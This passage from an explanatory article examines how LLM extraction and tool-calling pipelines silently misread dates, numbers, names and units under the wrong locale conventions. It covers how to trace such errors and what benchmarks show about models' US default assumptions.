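# Silent failures from cultural and formatting conventions in language model pipelines

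## What a silent convention failure is

A silent convention failure happens when a language model reads a value by the wrong country's conventions and returns a result that looks normal, so no later program raises an error. People write dates, numbers, names and addresses differently from one country to the next. These failures can therefore occur when businesses and public offices use language models to turn invoices, forms, medical records and messages into database fields or decisions.

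Suppose a supplier in Milan sends a customer in Seoul an invoice dated 03/04/2026, for 1.234 euros, addressed to Kim Min-jun. The supplier means 3 April, because Italians put the day first, but a reader used to American dates sees 4 March. The total is one thousand two hundred and thirty-four euros, because Italians mark thousands with a point, but British and American readers take the point for a decimal and see about one euro and twenty-three cents. Kim is the family name, which Koreans write first, so a program with separate boxes for given name and family name can easily record Min-jun as the surname.

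Each of these wrong values is valid for its type. 4 March 2026 is a real date. 1.234 is a number, and copying it from the page character by character produces the error, because most data formats treat the point as a decimal mark. "Min-jun" is a string of letters, which is all that most databases require of a surname. The pipeline therefore accepts the invoice. The payment falls due on the wrong day, the ledger shows one euro instead of more than a thousand, and a clerk who searches for customers called Kim does not find this one.

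An extraction pipeline is a chain of programs in which a language model turns documents or messages into structured fields that later steps use, usually without checking the original again. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), which presents a collection of 370 business documents for testing such systems, describes the usual arrangement, in which a user writes a schema that gives each field a name, a type and a plain-language description, and one invoice schema covers every vendor's invoices, however different they look.

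A schema check is an automatic test that the output has the required fields and data types. Model providers now build it into the model's output stage. Google's *Structured outputs*, the developer guide for its Gemini models, promises "predictable, type-safe results" and suggests extracting names and dates from text as a use. *ExtractBench* (2026), a Contextual AI benchmark unrelated to the other one of that name, explains how the structured output modes from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic work. A language model writes its output in small pieces called tokens. The provider compiles the schema into a grammar, which at each step rules out every token that would break the schema. A model under this constraint cannot put "April" where the schema requires a number, but it can still put 1.234 where the correct value is 1234, because the grammar allows both numbers.

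A silent failure is a wrong value that passes every automatic check and that later steps use as if it were right. For example, a program that only reads dates month first stops with an error on 25/04/2026, because there is no twenty-fifth month, and an engineer fixes it. But if 03/04/2026 is meant as 3 April, the same program reads it as 4 March and raises no error.

A locale is a language and region pair, such as British English, with its usual ways of writing dates, numbers, names and addresses. A convention is a shared rule for writing or laying out information, such as putting the day before the month. W3C's *Language Tags and Locale Identifiers for the World Wide Web* (2026), a draft from the body that sets web standards, defines a locale slightly more narrowly, as the identifier that stands for a set of such preferences. It also warns that a locale does not always determine the convention,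 since German speakers sort lists one way in dictionaries and another in phone books.

Normalisation means rewriting a value in one standard form, such as 2026-04-03 for a date. W3C calls such a format "locale-neutral" because programs can interpret it without knowing local conventions, and gives the ISO 8601 date formats as an example. Normalisation is good practice, but it hides how the original value was written. If a page contains 03/04/2026 and the pipeline stores it as 2026-03-04, every later step treats the date as 4 March, and nobody can tell from the field that the original could also have meant 3 April.

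### Two causes that look alike in the database

Sometimes a value has only one correct meaning, but the model cannot interpret its format. A Japanese invoice dated Reiwa 8, the eighth year of the current emperor's era, is from 2026, but a model with little exposure to era dates might return 2008. The name Kim Min-jun mostly fits here too, because anyone familiar with Korean names can tell which part is the family name.

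At other times the string has two valid readings and the model picks one. On its own, 03/04/2026 is an ambiguous value, and more learning about dates would not reveal which day the writer meant. The model can determine that only from a cue, which is anything in the input that points to a locale, such as the Milan address at the top of the invoice.

Statisticians call uncertainty from missing knowledge epistemic and uncertainty in the data aleatoric. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, apply the distinction to language models and argue that the two call for different remedies. An ambiguous input is a reason to ask for clarification or to abstain by marking the value as undecidable. Missing knowledge is a reason to hedge, use a tool or improve the model. A pipeline owner who pays for a stronger model may well fix the era date, but 03/04/2026, stripped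 of its cues, will still be undecidable.

To tell which cause is at work, a tester can apply to conventions a method proposed in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023). The method generates several clarifications of the input, runs the model on each, and combines the answers. For the date, one clarification would state that the page puts the day first and another that it puts the month first. If the model then consistently returns 3 April for the first and 4 March for the second, its uncertainty about the bare string came from the string's ambiguity. If it still gets the date wrong when the convention is spelled out, it lacks the knowledge. The part of the uncertainty due to ambiguity is H(Y|x) − E[H(Y|x,c)], where H(Y|x) is the uncertainty about the answer Y given the input x, and E[H(Y|x,c)] is the average uncertainty that remains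 after a clarification c.

The method cannot detect an ambiguity if the model gives the same answer whichever clarification it receives, a limitation that Nahum and colleagues prove in general form. If a model always returns 4 March, for example, the subtraction gives zero and the date appears unambiguous. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) makes the related point that the ambiguity of a string in the world need not match the ambiguity that a particular model registers. A single error can therefore have both causes, when the string has two readings and the model can produce only one of them. A confidence score is unlikely to flag that case, because the model gives no sign of doubt.

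### Why a rule that worked stops working

A short formula keeps the pieces apart. Let x be the string on the page, y its meaning and z the convention that the writer followed. Then

P(y|x) = Σz P(y|x,z) P(z|x)

The probability that a string x has meaning y is a sum over the possible conventions z. Each term is P(y|x,z), the probability of the meaning under that convention, multiplied by P(z|x), the probability that the writer followed that convention given the string. A model that cannot process Reiwa 8 gets P(y|x,z) wrong, because it produces the wrong year even when the convention is known. For 03/04/2026, P(y|x,z) is trivial because a day-first writer certainly means 3 April and a month-first writer certainly means 4 March, so the probability of each date depends only on P(z|x).

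Without cues, P(z|x) comes from the mix of documents that arrive. If 5% of them use day-first dates, and dates fall evenly over the year, then 03/04/2026 means 3 April with probability 0.05 and 4 March with probability 0.95. A cue shifts these probabilities, sometimes to certainty. Nahum and colleagues give the everyday example of asking whose face is on the ten-dollar bill. The question most likely refers to the United States bill, but Canada and Australia also have ten-dollar bills.

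*Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens when the mix of hidden subgroups in the data changes. Its running example is a prediction model that moves from one hospital to another. Both hospitals treat the same subgroups of patients, but in different proportions, and nobody has recorded which patient belongs to which subgroup. The relation between input and answer stays the same within each subgroup but changes across the whole population, because the proportions change. With documents, the hidden subgroups are the people who write the day first and the people who write the month first. Convention shift is a change in the mix of locales between the data a system was tested on and the data it receives in use.

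Two standard corrections for changed data do not help here. One assumes that P(y|x), the probability of each meaning given the input, stays the same, and the other assumes that P(x|y), the probability of each written form given the meaning, stays the same. Both change as day-first writers become more common, because 03/04 means 3 April more often and 3 April is written as 03/04 more often. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues derive a correction that multiplies each subgroup's old weight by the ratio of its new share to its old share, then rescales the results. If day-first documents go from 5% to 60% of the total, the weight on 3 April becomes 0.05 × (0.60 / 0.05) = 0.60, and the weight on 4 March becomes 0.95 × (0.40 / 0.95) = 0.40. The best guess changes from 4 March to 3 April, although the string is the same. A fixed rule cannot make this change because its output depends only on the characters.

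Of the 365 dates in an ordinary year, 144 (twelve months times twelve days) have a day no greater than 12, so either number could be the month. Twelve of these, such as 4 April, read the same either way, which leaves 132 ambiguous dates, or 36% of the year. A system that reads the month first unless the first number is too large to be a month will misread these 132 dates in day-first documents and read the others correctly.

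| Share of documents that are day-first | Dates wrong if the system always reads month first | Dates wrong if it always reads day first |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8% | 34.4% |
| 30% | 10.8% | 25.3% |
| 60% | 21.7% | 14.5% |

If 5% of documents are day-first, a test on a hundred documents would turn up about two wrong dates, which a busy reviewer might blame on bad scans. In a market where 60% are day-first, the same software gets more than one date in five wrong. Reversing the rule only lowers the error to 14.5%, and with an even split either rule gets about 18% of dates wrong. To do better, the software has to use cues to the date format or abstain.

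These figures assume that dates are spread evenly over the year, but business dates often aren't. A landlord who bills on the first of every month produces eleven ambiguous dates out of twelve, while one who bills on the last day produces none. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Recognition to Reasoning*, list the day-month swap among the errors in their comparison of Gemini-3-Pro with a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B on receipts.

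### How much a passed schema check leaves open

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether valid output was also correct in 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7. Each model received a text, a question and a schema, and the researchers compared every value it returned with an answer key. On 5,000 records built from Wikipedia passages, the median model complied with the schema 97.5% of the time, but the best exact-value accuracy was 83.0%, from GLM-4.7. On the same records, 99.97% of GPT-5.4's outputs met the schema, but 82.5% of its values matched the key, and fewer than half of its responses were right in every field. On 209 records from document images, which the models received as text transcripts, the best exact-value accuracy was 67.2%, from Gemma-4-31B.

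Only some of the missing 17% comes from misread values. Exact matching gives no credit for "First of December" where the key has "December 1st", or for an ISBN without the letters "ISBN" in front. A list in a different order loses points. A response that breaks the schema scores zero on all its values, so a little of GLM-4.7's shortfall comes from schema errors. Singh and colleagues also estimate that about 3% of the text records still had errors after their main review. Other mismatches are real errors, such as when one model changed a target market of "15 to 35 years" to "25 to 35".

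The benchmark also never varies the locale convention while holding the content fixed, so its scores don't measure how many errors come from conventions. Its authors work at JigsawStack, which sells extraction tools and has its own model, Interfaze-Beta, in the ranking. By July 2026, Interfaze's *Structured Output Benchmark (SOB) Leaderboard* covered 29 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best text score, 84.5%, slightly above the previous best, and the best image score was unchanged. The tests ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and they predate the strongest models of late 2026.

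Stricter schema enforcement does not prevent silent failures. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested 22 open models and GPT-4o, all of them now old, on 995 synthetic workplace emails. When the schema appeared only in the prompt, 37% of the smallest DeepSeek-R1 model's faulty outputs lacked a required field, an error that a program can detect. When the software also enforced the schema, none did, but 99.7% of the faulty outputs contained a wrong value, which a program cannot detect. GPT-4o never dropped a field in either setting, yet its faulty outputs rose from 473 to 555 with enforcement.

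Newer systems can do much better than 83% on other material. Zhang and colleagues report F1 scores, which penalize both missed and surplus values, of 95.6% for LlamaExtract Agentic Plus, their own company's product, and 93.6% for OpenAI's coding agent Codex running GPT-5.5. They convert dates to ISO form before comparing them, so harmless differences in format don't lower the score. These high scores are still weak evidence about conventions because of how the answer key was built. For the real documents outside the scanned forms, a value on which several extraction systems agreed became the candidate answer, and where more than one reading was defensible, the team rewrote the field description until the systems converged. This is a sensible way to build a fair test of extraction, but it tends to remove ambiguous values. If every system had read 03/04/2026 as 4 March, the answer key could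 have recorded 4 March too.

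## Tracing where a convention gets lost in a pipeline

A wrong date in a database looks the same whichever program produced it. To find the fault, a tester can follow one value from the page to the decision. The usual steps are upload, text recognition, prompt, model output, parser, database and decision rule. The tester picks a document whose correct reading someone can confirm, such as the Milan invoice, and records the exact characters of the value as they enter and leave each step. The tester also notes what locale information was available at each step, such as a country code, a language setting or the supplier's address.

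A pipeline can lose the information needed to interpret a value several steps before a wrong value appears. Suppose a customer uploads a cropped receipt dated 03/04, the upload form records "Italy", and the prompt leaves the country out. The first wrong value in the log is the model's output, 4 March, but the fault lies in the prompt. To confirm this, the tester can add "Italy" to the prompt by hand and rerun the pipeline from there. If the model now returns 3 April, the omission caused the error.

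Tracing an ambiguous date alongside an unambiguous one helps. EilidhB (2021) reported that a chatbot on Genesys, a customer-service platform, interpreted 01/08/2021 as 8 January but correctly interpreted 31/08/2021 as 31 August. This pattern suggests that one step treats the first number as the month unless that gives an impossible date. Customers could choose British English, but the setting had no effect on the dates. According to the platform's product managers, the underlying language engine supported only American English.

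### The seven steps

A document can arrive with information that isn't in the file, such as the account it came through and the sender's country. A pipeline that stores only the file loses this information, which can be detected by comparing the upload record with the next step's input. Chat messages can lose their context too. According to Microsoft's *Accommodate time zones*, a guide to its agent-building product Copilot Studio, an agent looks for a time zone in a system variable, then in what the chat channel sends, and otherwise uses UTC. If neither provides one, the agent could interpret "today", typed in Seoul at 8:30 a.m. on 3 April, as 2 April, because it is still 23:30 on 2 April in UTC.

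Text recognition turns the image into characters and can damage a separator or lose a cue. In June 2023, Google Cloud's *Document AI release notes* listed a known issue in which currency symbols in Japanese documents, such as the yen sign, could come out as a slash. This error removes a clue that the document comes from Japan. Keeping the page image with the recognised text makes it possible to trace such errors to this step. Some damage is easy to catch. ServiceNow's *Data normalization* gives the example of 11.12.2o23, a date with a letter o in the year, which the company's document tool does not convert.

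A developer writes the prompt once, but the country must be added for each document, so it is easy to leave out. The template in the code won't show that it is missing. The tester needs the complete prompt as the model received it, including the field descriptions and any examples, since an example date such as 12/31/2025 is a cue for the United States.

At the model output, the tester needs the original characters as well as the normalised value. Google Cloud's *Normalization* describes a service that returns both. Comparing them shows that a conversion took place, but not why the software used a particular reading. The reason can be a default convention described in the vendor's documentation. Until an update in August 2024, the generative version of Google Cloud's custom extractor read a date month first whenever it could also be read day first, and took a bare dollar sign to mean US rather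 than Canadian dollars. The update added a step that infers the region from the document.

The parser, which turns the output into a typed value, may depend on a library's default or the server's regional settings. The same code can then read 03/04 as 3 April on a laptop in Milan and as 4 March in an American data centre. This can be tested by giving the string directly to the parser, without the model, and changing the machine's locale. Sometimes the wrong value is enough to identify the parsing rule that produced it. InoL (2025), in *Is it possible to influence Document Understanding pre-trained model?*, reported that Oracle's extraction service turned 1.817,70 into 1.8177. Deleting the comma as a thousands separator would have that effect, making the amount a thousand times too small. Setting the language to German corrected the number, but InoL had invoices in many languages and notations.

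A database import or a reporting tool may parse the value again. In StarsandDents's thread on a Microsoft forum, another user explained that SharePoint can show a date day first while Power BI, the reporting tool that loads it, reads it month first. The tester should compare the value and its data type on both sides of the import.

Whether a misread date goes unnoticed depends on the rule that uses it. EilidhB's two dates were 30 days apart, but the chatbot read them as 235 days apart, enough to change the outcome of any rule with a 30-day limit. Other rules expose the error. In *Oracle Digital Assistant* (2025), a forum user asks how to change the default American date format and gives the example "book leave from 08/09/2025 to 12/09/2025". A British employee means five days in September, but the American reading runs from 9 August to 9 December, and a rule that caps leave at thirty days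 would reject it.

If a person confirms the value before it takes effect, the trace should include the confirmation screen. afleury (2026) reported in *Support Locale-Specific Date Formatting in In-Bot Fillable Forms* that the Moveworks assistant shows Australian users dates month first, whatever their settings. An Australian who approves 04/08/2026 may read it as 4 August when it means 8 April.

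### Cases from products in use

SAP's *Locale date format in prompts misinterpreted as another region* is a support notice about Joule, the assistant in SAP's business software. A British user types the date on which a change such as a pay rise takes effect, and Joule interprets it as an American date. SAP lists all versions of Joule as affected. The public part of the notice gives neither a cause nor a fix, so readers can't tell whether the software failed to pass on the user's locale or the model received it and ignored it.

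A second notice from SAP describes almost the same symptom in its ordinary automation product, where a bot fills in web forms by following a script. The bot had to enter 1 September 2025, which Germans write as 01.09.2025, but it entered 09.01.2025, which is 9 January. That step doesn't require a language model. IBM's *Interpretation of data fields for date is incorrect for UK locale* reports a similar fault in document-capture software, when the program rewrites a British date for export. Oracle's *Forms Recognition Verifier Invoice Date "MM" and "DD" Values are Swapped* describes the reverse swap, in which the software turns American dates into day-first ones, but only when both numbers are 12 or less. A team that replaces its language model because of swapped dates, without first tracing one through the pipeline, may still get swapped dates.

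Users of UiPath, another automation product, did trace such a fault. In the thread *Date Format issue in Document Understanding*, started by Palve_Priyanka, one user found the correct date in the extractor's output file but a swapped one in the fields the software derived from it, which puts the fault after extraction. The same user later wrote that UiPath's support staff had confirmed a bug and promised a fix in version 23.10, but someone else reported a similar problem on version 24.4.5, with the same date format coming out right on some invoice layouts and wrong on others.

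A fixed default cannot explain every case. *Invoice date format is not consistent* (Futloo, 2024) reports two results from Microsoft's invoice model, which correctly read 05/02/2024 as 5 February but misread 04/03/2024 as 3 April. The model put the day first in one date and the month first in the other, so something about the individual documents must have affected the choice. A Microsoft moderator called it a known issue. Yutong, also a Microsoft moderator, told another customer that the date format depends on how the model has read the locale. *Invoice date month and date are switched in Document Intelligence invoice prebuilt-model* (Phan, 2024) reported the same swap a month after Futloo. The moderator who replied suspected a wrong locale setting but could not rule out a bug without the invoice.

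When a service infers the wrong locale, the customer may be unable to correct it. In *Date Format in Document Information Extraction*, carlonnheim asked how to specify the date format of documents sent to SAP's extraction service. An SAP specialist replied that the service uses several aspects of the document to determine the format but still gets some dates wrong. The specialist added that SAP planned to add a setting but had not scheduled it.

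Some reports describe a system that worked and then stopped. In *Date Formatting issue EU to US*, a user of a receipt-reading app says the app read American dates correctly until it interpreted 1/6/2025 as 1 June. The user's locale was already US English, and a change to the prompt fixed the problem. Another participant asked whether the trouble had begun on 1 January, but nobody answered. The timing matters because every date from 13 to 31 December is unambiguous, so an app that went live in late December could have had the wrong default from the start but not misread a date until January.

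A vendor's update is another possible cause. In *The google normalization changes the date format in the Docuement AI*, Aztec_muskan reported that a custom invoice parser on Google's service had begun to swap the day and month in dates it used to convert correctly, and that retraining it did not help. Retraining changes how the parser finds a date on the page, so it would not fix the error if, as the user believed, a separate normaliser then rewrites the date.

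These reports establish that the failure occurs in products on sale, and a few of them identify where in the pipeline it happens, but none shows how often. People post about wrong values they have noticed, so failures that nobody notices go unreported. The reports also don't give the number of documents the software read correctly, and a vendor's notice may concern one customer or thousands.

The best-documented harm to people comes from asylum cases, though these involve translation rather than conventions. Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023) describes a Pashto-speaking refugee whose claim a US court denied because her written application did not match her interviews. The translator Uma Mirkhail reviewed the documents and traced the mismatch to an automated translation tool. The tool had changed "I" to "we", according to the AI Incident Database,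 which describes the link as alleged. The altered sentences were fluent and plausible, and the harm came at the decision step, when the court compared the two accounts.

Errors with names and dates also occur in asylum translation. The Japan Times (2023), citing critics, reported names translated as months of the year and incorrect time frames. The critics included the founder of Respond Crisis Translation, a group that has translated more than 13,000 asylum applications. In *AI's 'insane' translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases*, published by Context, a translator describes a Brazilian's application that gave the wrong city and state, and believes these mistakes led to its rejection. Neither outlet traces a denial to a misread date or number format.

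### When the model fills in a program's arguments

In many newer systems, the model's output goes straight to another program. A tool call is a request the model writes that names a function and supplies values for its arguments. For example, to answer a question about next week's weather, a model might call get_weather with "New York" as the location and 7 as the number of days. Arguments follow conventions, as database fields do, and a tool may also expect them in a particular language.

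*Lost in Execution* (Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the user's language differs from the tool's. It took single requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard English test, and translated them into Chinese, Hindi and Igbo, but left the functions in English. The 13 models included GPT-5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.1, all weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. Often a model understood the request and chose the right function, but copied the user's word into an argument where the answer key had an English one. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the error rates for five of the models.

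| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% |

The models did better in Igbo than in Chinese, although they have seen far less Igbo. They rarely copied Igbo words into the arguments, and more of their Igbo errors came from misunderstanding the request. In another version of the test, Luo and colleagues translated the request but left the argument values in English. GPT-5 and Llama 3.1-70B then made fewer errors than with full translation, and some models matched or beat their English scores. For Chinese and Hindi, then, the problem was mostly the form of the value.

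Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, study argument language mismatch. They hold that a value taken from the user should stay in the user's language unless the tool's specification requires another. If a Spanish customer adds "pan sin gluten" to an order, the correct argument is "pan sin gluten", not "gluten-free bread". Under the English-only rule of Luo and colleagues, "gluten-free bread" would be correct instead. The right language is therefore a convention of the tool, and a tester has to look it up in the specification or in the data that the tool searches.

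The Amazon team translated the Berkeley test into several languages and kept 832 turns in which a value needed translating or the untrained model had already made this error. On one portion of these turns, Qwen2.5-14B, an old and fairly small model, chose the right tool 91.5% of the time. It kept the text arguments in the user's language in 52.3% of turns and got the whole call right in 32.3%. Adding an instruction to preserve the user's language raised the last two figures to 59.9% and 36.1%. On the other portion, values from a fixed list were in the right language 92.3% of the time, compared with 61.7% for named entities and 48.5% for free text. The team selected turns prone to the error, so these rates don't apply to ordinary traffic.

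The paper also understates its finding. It attributes about 30% of the untrained model's failures to language mismatch, but its formula counts the calls that were still wrong after the language was right. In the same figures, calls with the right tool and argument names but a value in the wrong language account for 39.1 of the 67.7 percentage points of failure, or 58%.

Argument values are also the weak point in Arabic tool calls. In *Tool Calling for Arabic LLMs*, Ersoy, Altinisik and colleagues (2025) trained a 9-billion-parameter model, Fanar, on English tool calls and tested it on Arabic requests. On two test sets drawn from the same sources as the training data, the model picked the right function at least 97% of the time, but got the function and every argument right in only 69% and 61% of cases. Training on Arabic calls raised the last two figures to 78% and 75%. The researchers standardised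 dates and numbers before scoring. A scoring program that rewrites dates applies its own default convention, so a tester should trace that program too.

Agents can also fail more often when their tool descriptions are in several languages. *SEATauBench* (2026), a test of agents in Southeast Asian languages, found that average task success fell from 0.68 with English descriptions to 0.55 when some were in Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Chinese. Most of the drop occurred when the first of these languages was added.

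These studies do not show how many of the errors would be silent. Luo and colleagues compared each call with an answer key and did not run it, so a mismatch counts as a failure whatever the tool would have done. Given a Chinese city name, some tools would fail visibly with an error message, and others would work. A third kind would fail silently by searching an English database and returning an empty list, and the assistant might then tell the user that no flights exist. One of the Amazon team's examples also doesn't account for how the tool would respond. For a flight "para mañana", they mark the date "mañana" as correct and "tomorrow" as wrong, although many booking systems would reject both and require a calendar date.

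Dates and numbers are more dangerous here than words. A booking tool that receives 2026-03-04 will book 4 March without raising an error, even if the user meant 3 April. To tell visible failures from silent ones, the tester has to run the calls against a test copy of the tool and check what it booked, ordered or returned.

### Which fields to trace first

Tracing takes time, so it makes sense to start with errors that do a lot of harm and are unlikely to be noticed. The size of an error is a poor guide to which ones to trace first. If an invoice total is a thousand times too small, the supplier will usually notice when the payment arrives, but a weight in the wrong unit can look ordinary. The ratings below are judgements that assume an organisation has no checks beyond the schema, and each organisation should replace them with its own.

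| Field | On the page | Stored | Where to look first | Chance that someone notices | Cost if nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's weight | 66 lb | 66 kg | Recognised text, then the unit in the field description | Low: 66 kg is a normal adult weight | Severe: a dose based on weight more than doubles |
| Payment due date | 03/04/2026, day first | 4 March 2026 | Model output beside the parsed date | Low: few suppliers complain of payment 30 days early | Moderate: money leaves early on every such invoice |
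| Family name | Kim Min-jun | Min-jun | Field descriptions in the prompt | Low until a search for Kim fails | Slight in a mailing list, high in a benefits office that misses a match |
| Leave dates | 08/09/2025 to 12/09/2025, day first | 9 August to 9 December | User's locale in the prompt | High: the request covers four months | Moderate: wrong leave and payroll records |
| Invoice total | 1.817,70 euros | 1.8177 euros | Parser's number setting | High: the supplier receives less than two euros | High: the accounts are wrong by a factor of 1,000 |

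## Finding out which convention a model assumes

Sometimes a tester traces a failure to the model itself. For example, the model receives the string 03/04/2026 intact, with nothing in the prompt to indicate a country, and outputs 4 March. The tester then needs to know whether the model reads all such dates month first, and what would change that.

A model's default convention is the one it uses when the input does not settle which convention applies. In the earlier formula, this is the convention z to which the model assigns the highest probability when the string x comes without cues. A tester has to measure it from outside the model, by asking a question whose answer depends on the locale and leaving the locale out. The tester then adds cues one at a time, such as a personal name, then a phone number, then the name of the country, and notes when the answer changes.

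At each level, it helps to ask the model in a separate request which country the input comes from. If the model still gives 4 March for an Italian invoice, its answer about the country shows whether it failed to recognise the Milan address as Italian or recognised it and read the date month first anyway. More cues might help in the first case but probably not in the second.

### Leaving the locale out

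*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) introduces LocQA, a test of models' defaults. Its 44 questions cover facts such as the national emergency phone number and the start of the fiscal year, and one asks for the common date format. Translators put the questions into 12 languages and kept the locale ambiguous. In Hebrew, for example, they used a general word for "parliament" because "Knesset" would have pointed to Israel. Annotators supplied answers for 49 locales, 20 of them Spanish-speaking.

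The researchers tested the questions on 32 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, all older than the strongest models of late 2026. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged the replies, and its judgments matched human judgments for 92% of a sample of 80.

With no locale in the question, accuracy is the wrong measure, so LocQA scores a tendency instead:

US bias = P_obs − P_exp

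P_obs is the share of questions on which the model's reply includes the US answer. P_exp is the share expected by coincidence, since some local answers match the American one. For example, the answer key gives 21 as the drinking age in both Indonesia and the United States, so a reply of "21" to the Indonesian question isn't evidence of bias. To calculate P_exp, the researchers take the fraction of the language's locales whose answer matches the US one for each question. If 5 of the 20 Spanish-speaking locales matched, that question would contribute 0.25. They average these fractions over the questions, then over the 11 languages other than English.

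On average, the US answer appeared in 50% of replies, against 26% expected by coincidence, so the average bias was 0.50 − 0.26 = 0.24. The bias of individual models ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

The score counts any reply that offers the US answer as correct, even alongside other answers, so a score of 0.24 does not mean that models gave the wrong country's answer a quarter of the time. In 17.5% of replies, the model gave the right local answer and added the American one. For example, one model asked in Korean for "my international phone code" listed the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan. In another 8.7%, the model preferred the US-aligned option among several that were valid for the language, such as giving 911 as the emergency number in Spanish, which is right in Mexico but wrong in Spain. In 6.5%, the model replaced the local answer with the US one. For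 example, one model asked in French about the signing of "the constitution" gave the date for the American constitution.

A person can pick the right phone code from a list of three, but a database field holds only one value. For extraction, the most important replies are therefore the 15.2% that replaced the local answer or preferred the US one. The bias also varied by topic, from 0.05 for law to 0.30 for questions about the state and country. The date-format question is one of nine about language, which together scored 0.23. The results are published only by topic, so they don't show any model's default date format.

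LocQA also compares countries that share a language. Each country's score is its share of the matches in the model's answers divided by its share in the answer key, so a score above 1 means the model over-represents that country. Among Spanish-speaking locales, the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina scored above 1, and Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador scored below it. In English, the models under-represented Australia, New Zealand and South Africa. Countries with more speakers tended to score higher, but scores rose by only 0.19 for each tenfold increase in population, and population accounted for 41% of the variation.

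Knowing a document's language is not enough to identify its conventions. Spaniards use a decimal comma and Mexicans use a decimal point, so 1.234 is ambiguous even on a page known to be in Spanish.

Mor-Lan and colleagues also compared open models of 4 to 72 billion parameters before and after instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows requests. The tuned versions had a higher US bias in every model family, although they generally treated countries that share a language more evenly. They also listed more answers per question, and the increase in the number of answers had a correlation of 0.95 with the increase in US bias.

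This finding may matter less for extraction, because a model that lists five countries has more chances to mention the United States, and a schema with one field doesn't allow a list. The score is also sensitive to evasive replies. The judge found no usable answer in 18.2% of replies, and models that gave fewer concrete answers tended to score lower on US bias, although the models ranked similarly without those replies.

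Naming the locale in the prompt does not always remove the default. With prompts such as "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?", US answers made up a larger share of the errors in the more accurate of the strong models. A more accurate model can still give fewer wrong US answers overall. For example, a model that is wrong on 10% of questions, with a quarter of those errors American, would give wrong US answers to 2.5% of questions, compared with 3% for a model that is wrong on 30% with a tenth of its errors American. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) similarly reports that asking for British English reduced American forms in generated text but did not consistently eliminate them.

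### When the model has to commit to one answer

A chatbot can reply that the answer depends on the country, but a model in an extraction pipeline usually has to return a value. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) measured the effect of this requirement, though for legal and administrative questions rather than documents. The study gave seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, 60 short prompts that named no country, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", in both English and Chinese. A bilingual annotator recorded which country's rules each reply used. The table pools the results for all seven models.

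| Language and instruction | US rules | China's rules | Another country's rules | Several countries, or none in particular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no instruction | 23.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 71.7% |
| English, "Give only one answer" | 74.5% | 0.7% | 16.0% | 8.8% |
| Chinese, no instruction | 1.0% | 51.0% | 0.2% | 47.9% |
| Chinese, "Give only one answer" | 2.4% | 53.3% | 1.0% | 43.3% |

In English, the instruction to give one answer tripled the share of replies that used US rules, although it did not mention countries. A model asked in a chat window how it would read 03/04/2026 may explain both readings, but the same model may write 4 March without comment when the schema allows only one date. Measuring the default therefore requires the schema and prompt that the pipeline will use.

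The Chinese rows are evidence against a universal American default, because US rules almost never appeared there, whether the model's developer was American or Chinese. LocQA found a US bias on average across languages other than English, but it counts every mention of the US answer, whereas Wang and Suresh recorded only the main framework. Their study can't establish why language matters so much, because the translated wording or hidden instructions from the provider could contribute.

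Ordinary use reveals the default less often. *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on English questions that people had asked chatbots. A judging model flagged replies that defaulted to US laws, institutions or norms when the question gave no sign of a country. It flagged 9.1% of replies without web search and 13.1% with it. Some questions, such as which foods are high in protein, have much the same answer everywhere, so these figures understate the rate among questions where the country matters. They also give no reason to expect web search to correct a default, although Gemini's rate fell with it.

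### Recognising the country but not using it

Asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o, now an old model, answered orange, but it correctly answered green when asked about pumpkins in Japan. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın et al., 2025) calls this difference the explicit–implicit localization gap. It compares accuracy when the prompt said where the user lived with accuracy when the language was the only clue. Across seven models, including Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, the gap was usually above 10 percentage points. Adding a single local word to the prompt, such as a dish, currency or city name, reduced it sharply.

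Their comparison is imperfect for this purpose because the prompts that named the country were in English and the others were in the local language. Part of the gap may reflect weaker performance in the local language.

*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) avoids the problem by keeping the conversations in English. Its dataset, CAPRI, simulates users from Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the US. Each conversation ends with a question about a picture, such as how far apart two cats are or what a chair costs. The researchers score only the unit, not whether the distance or price is right. A French user, for example, should get metres and euros.

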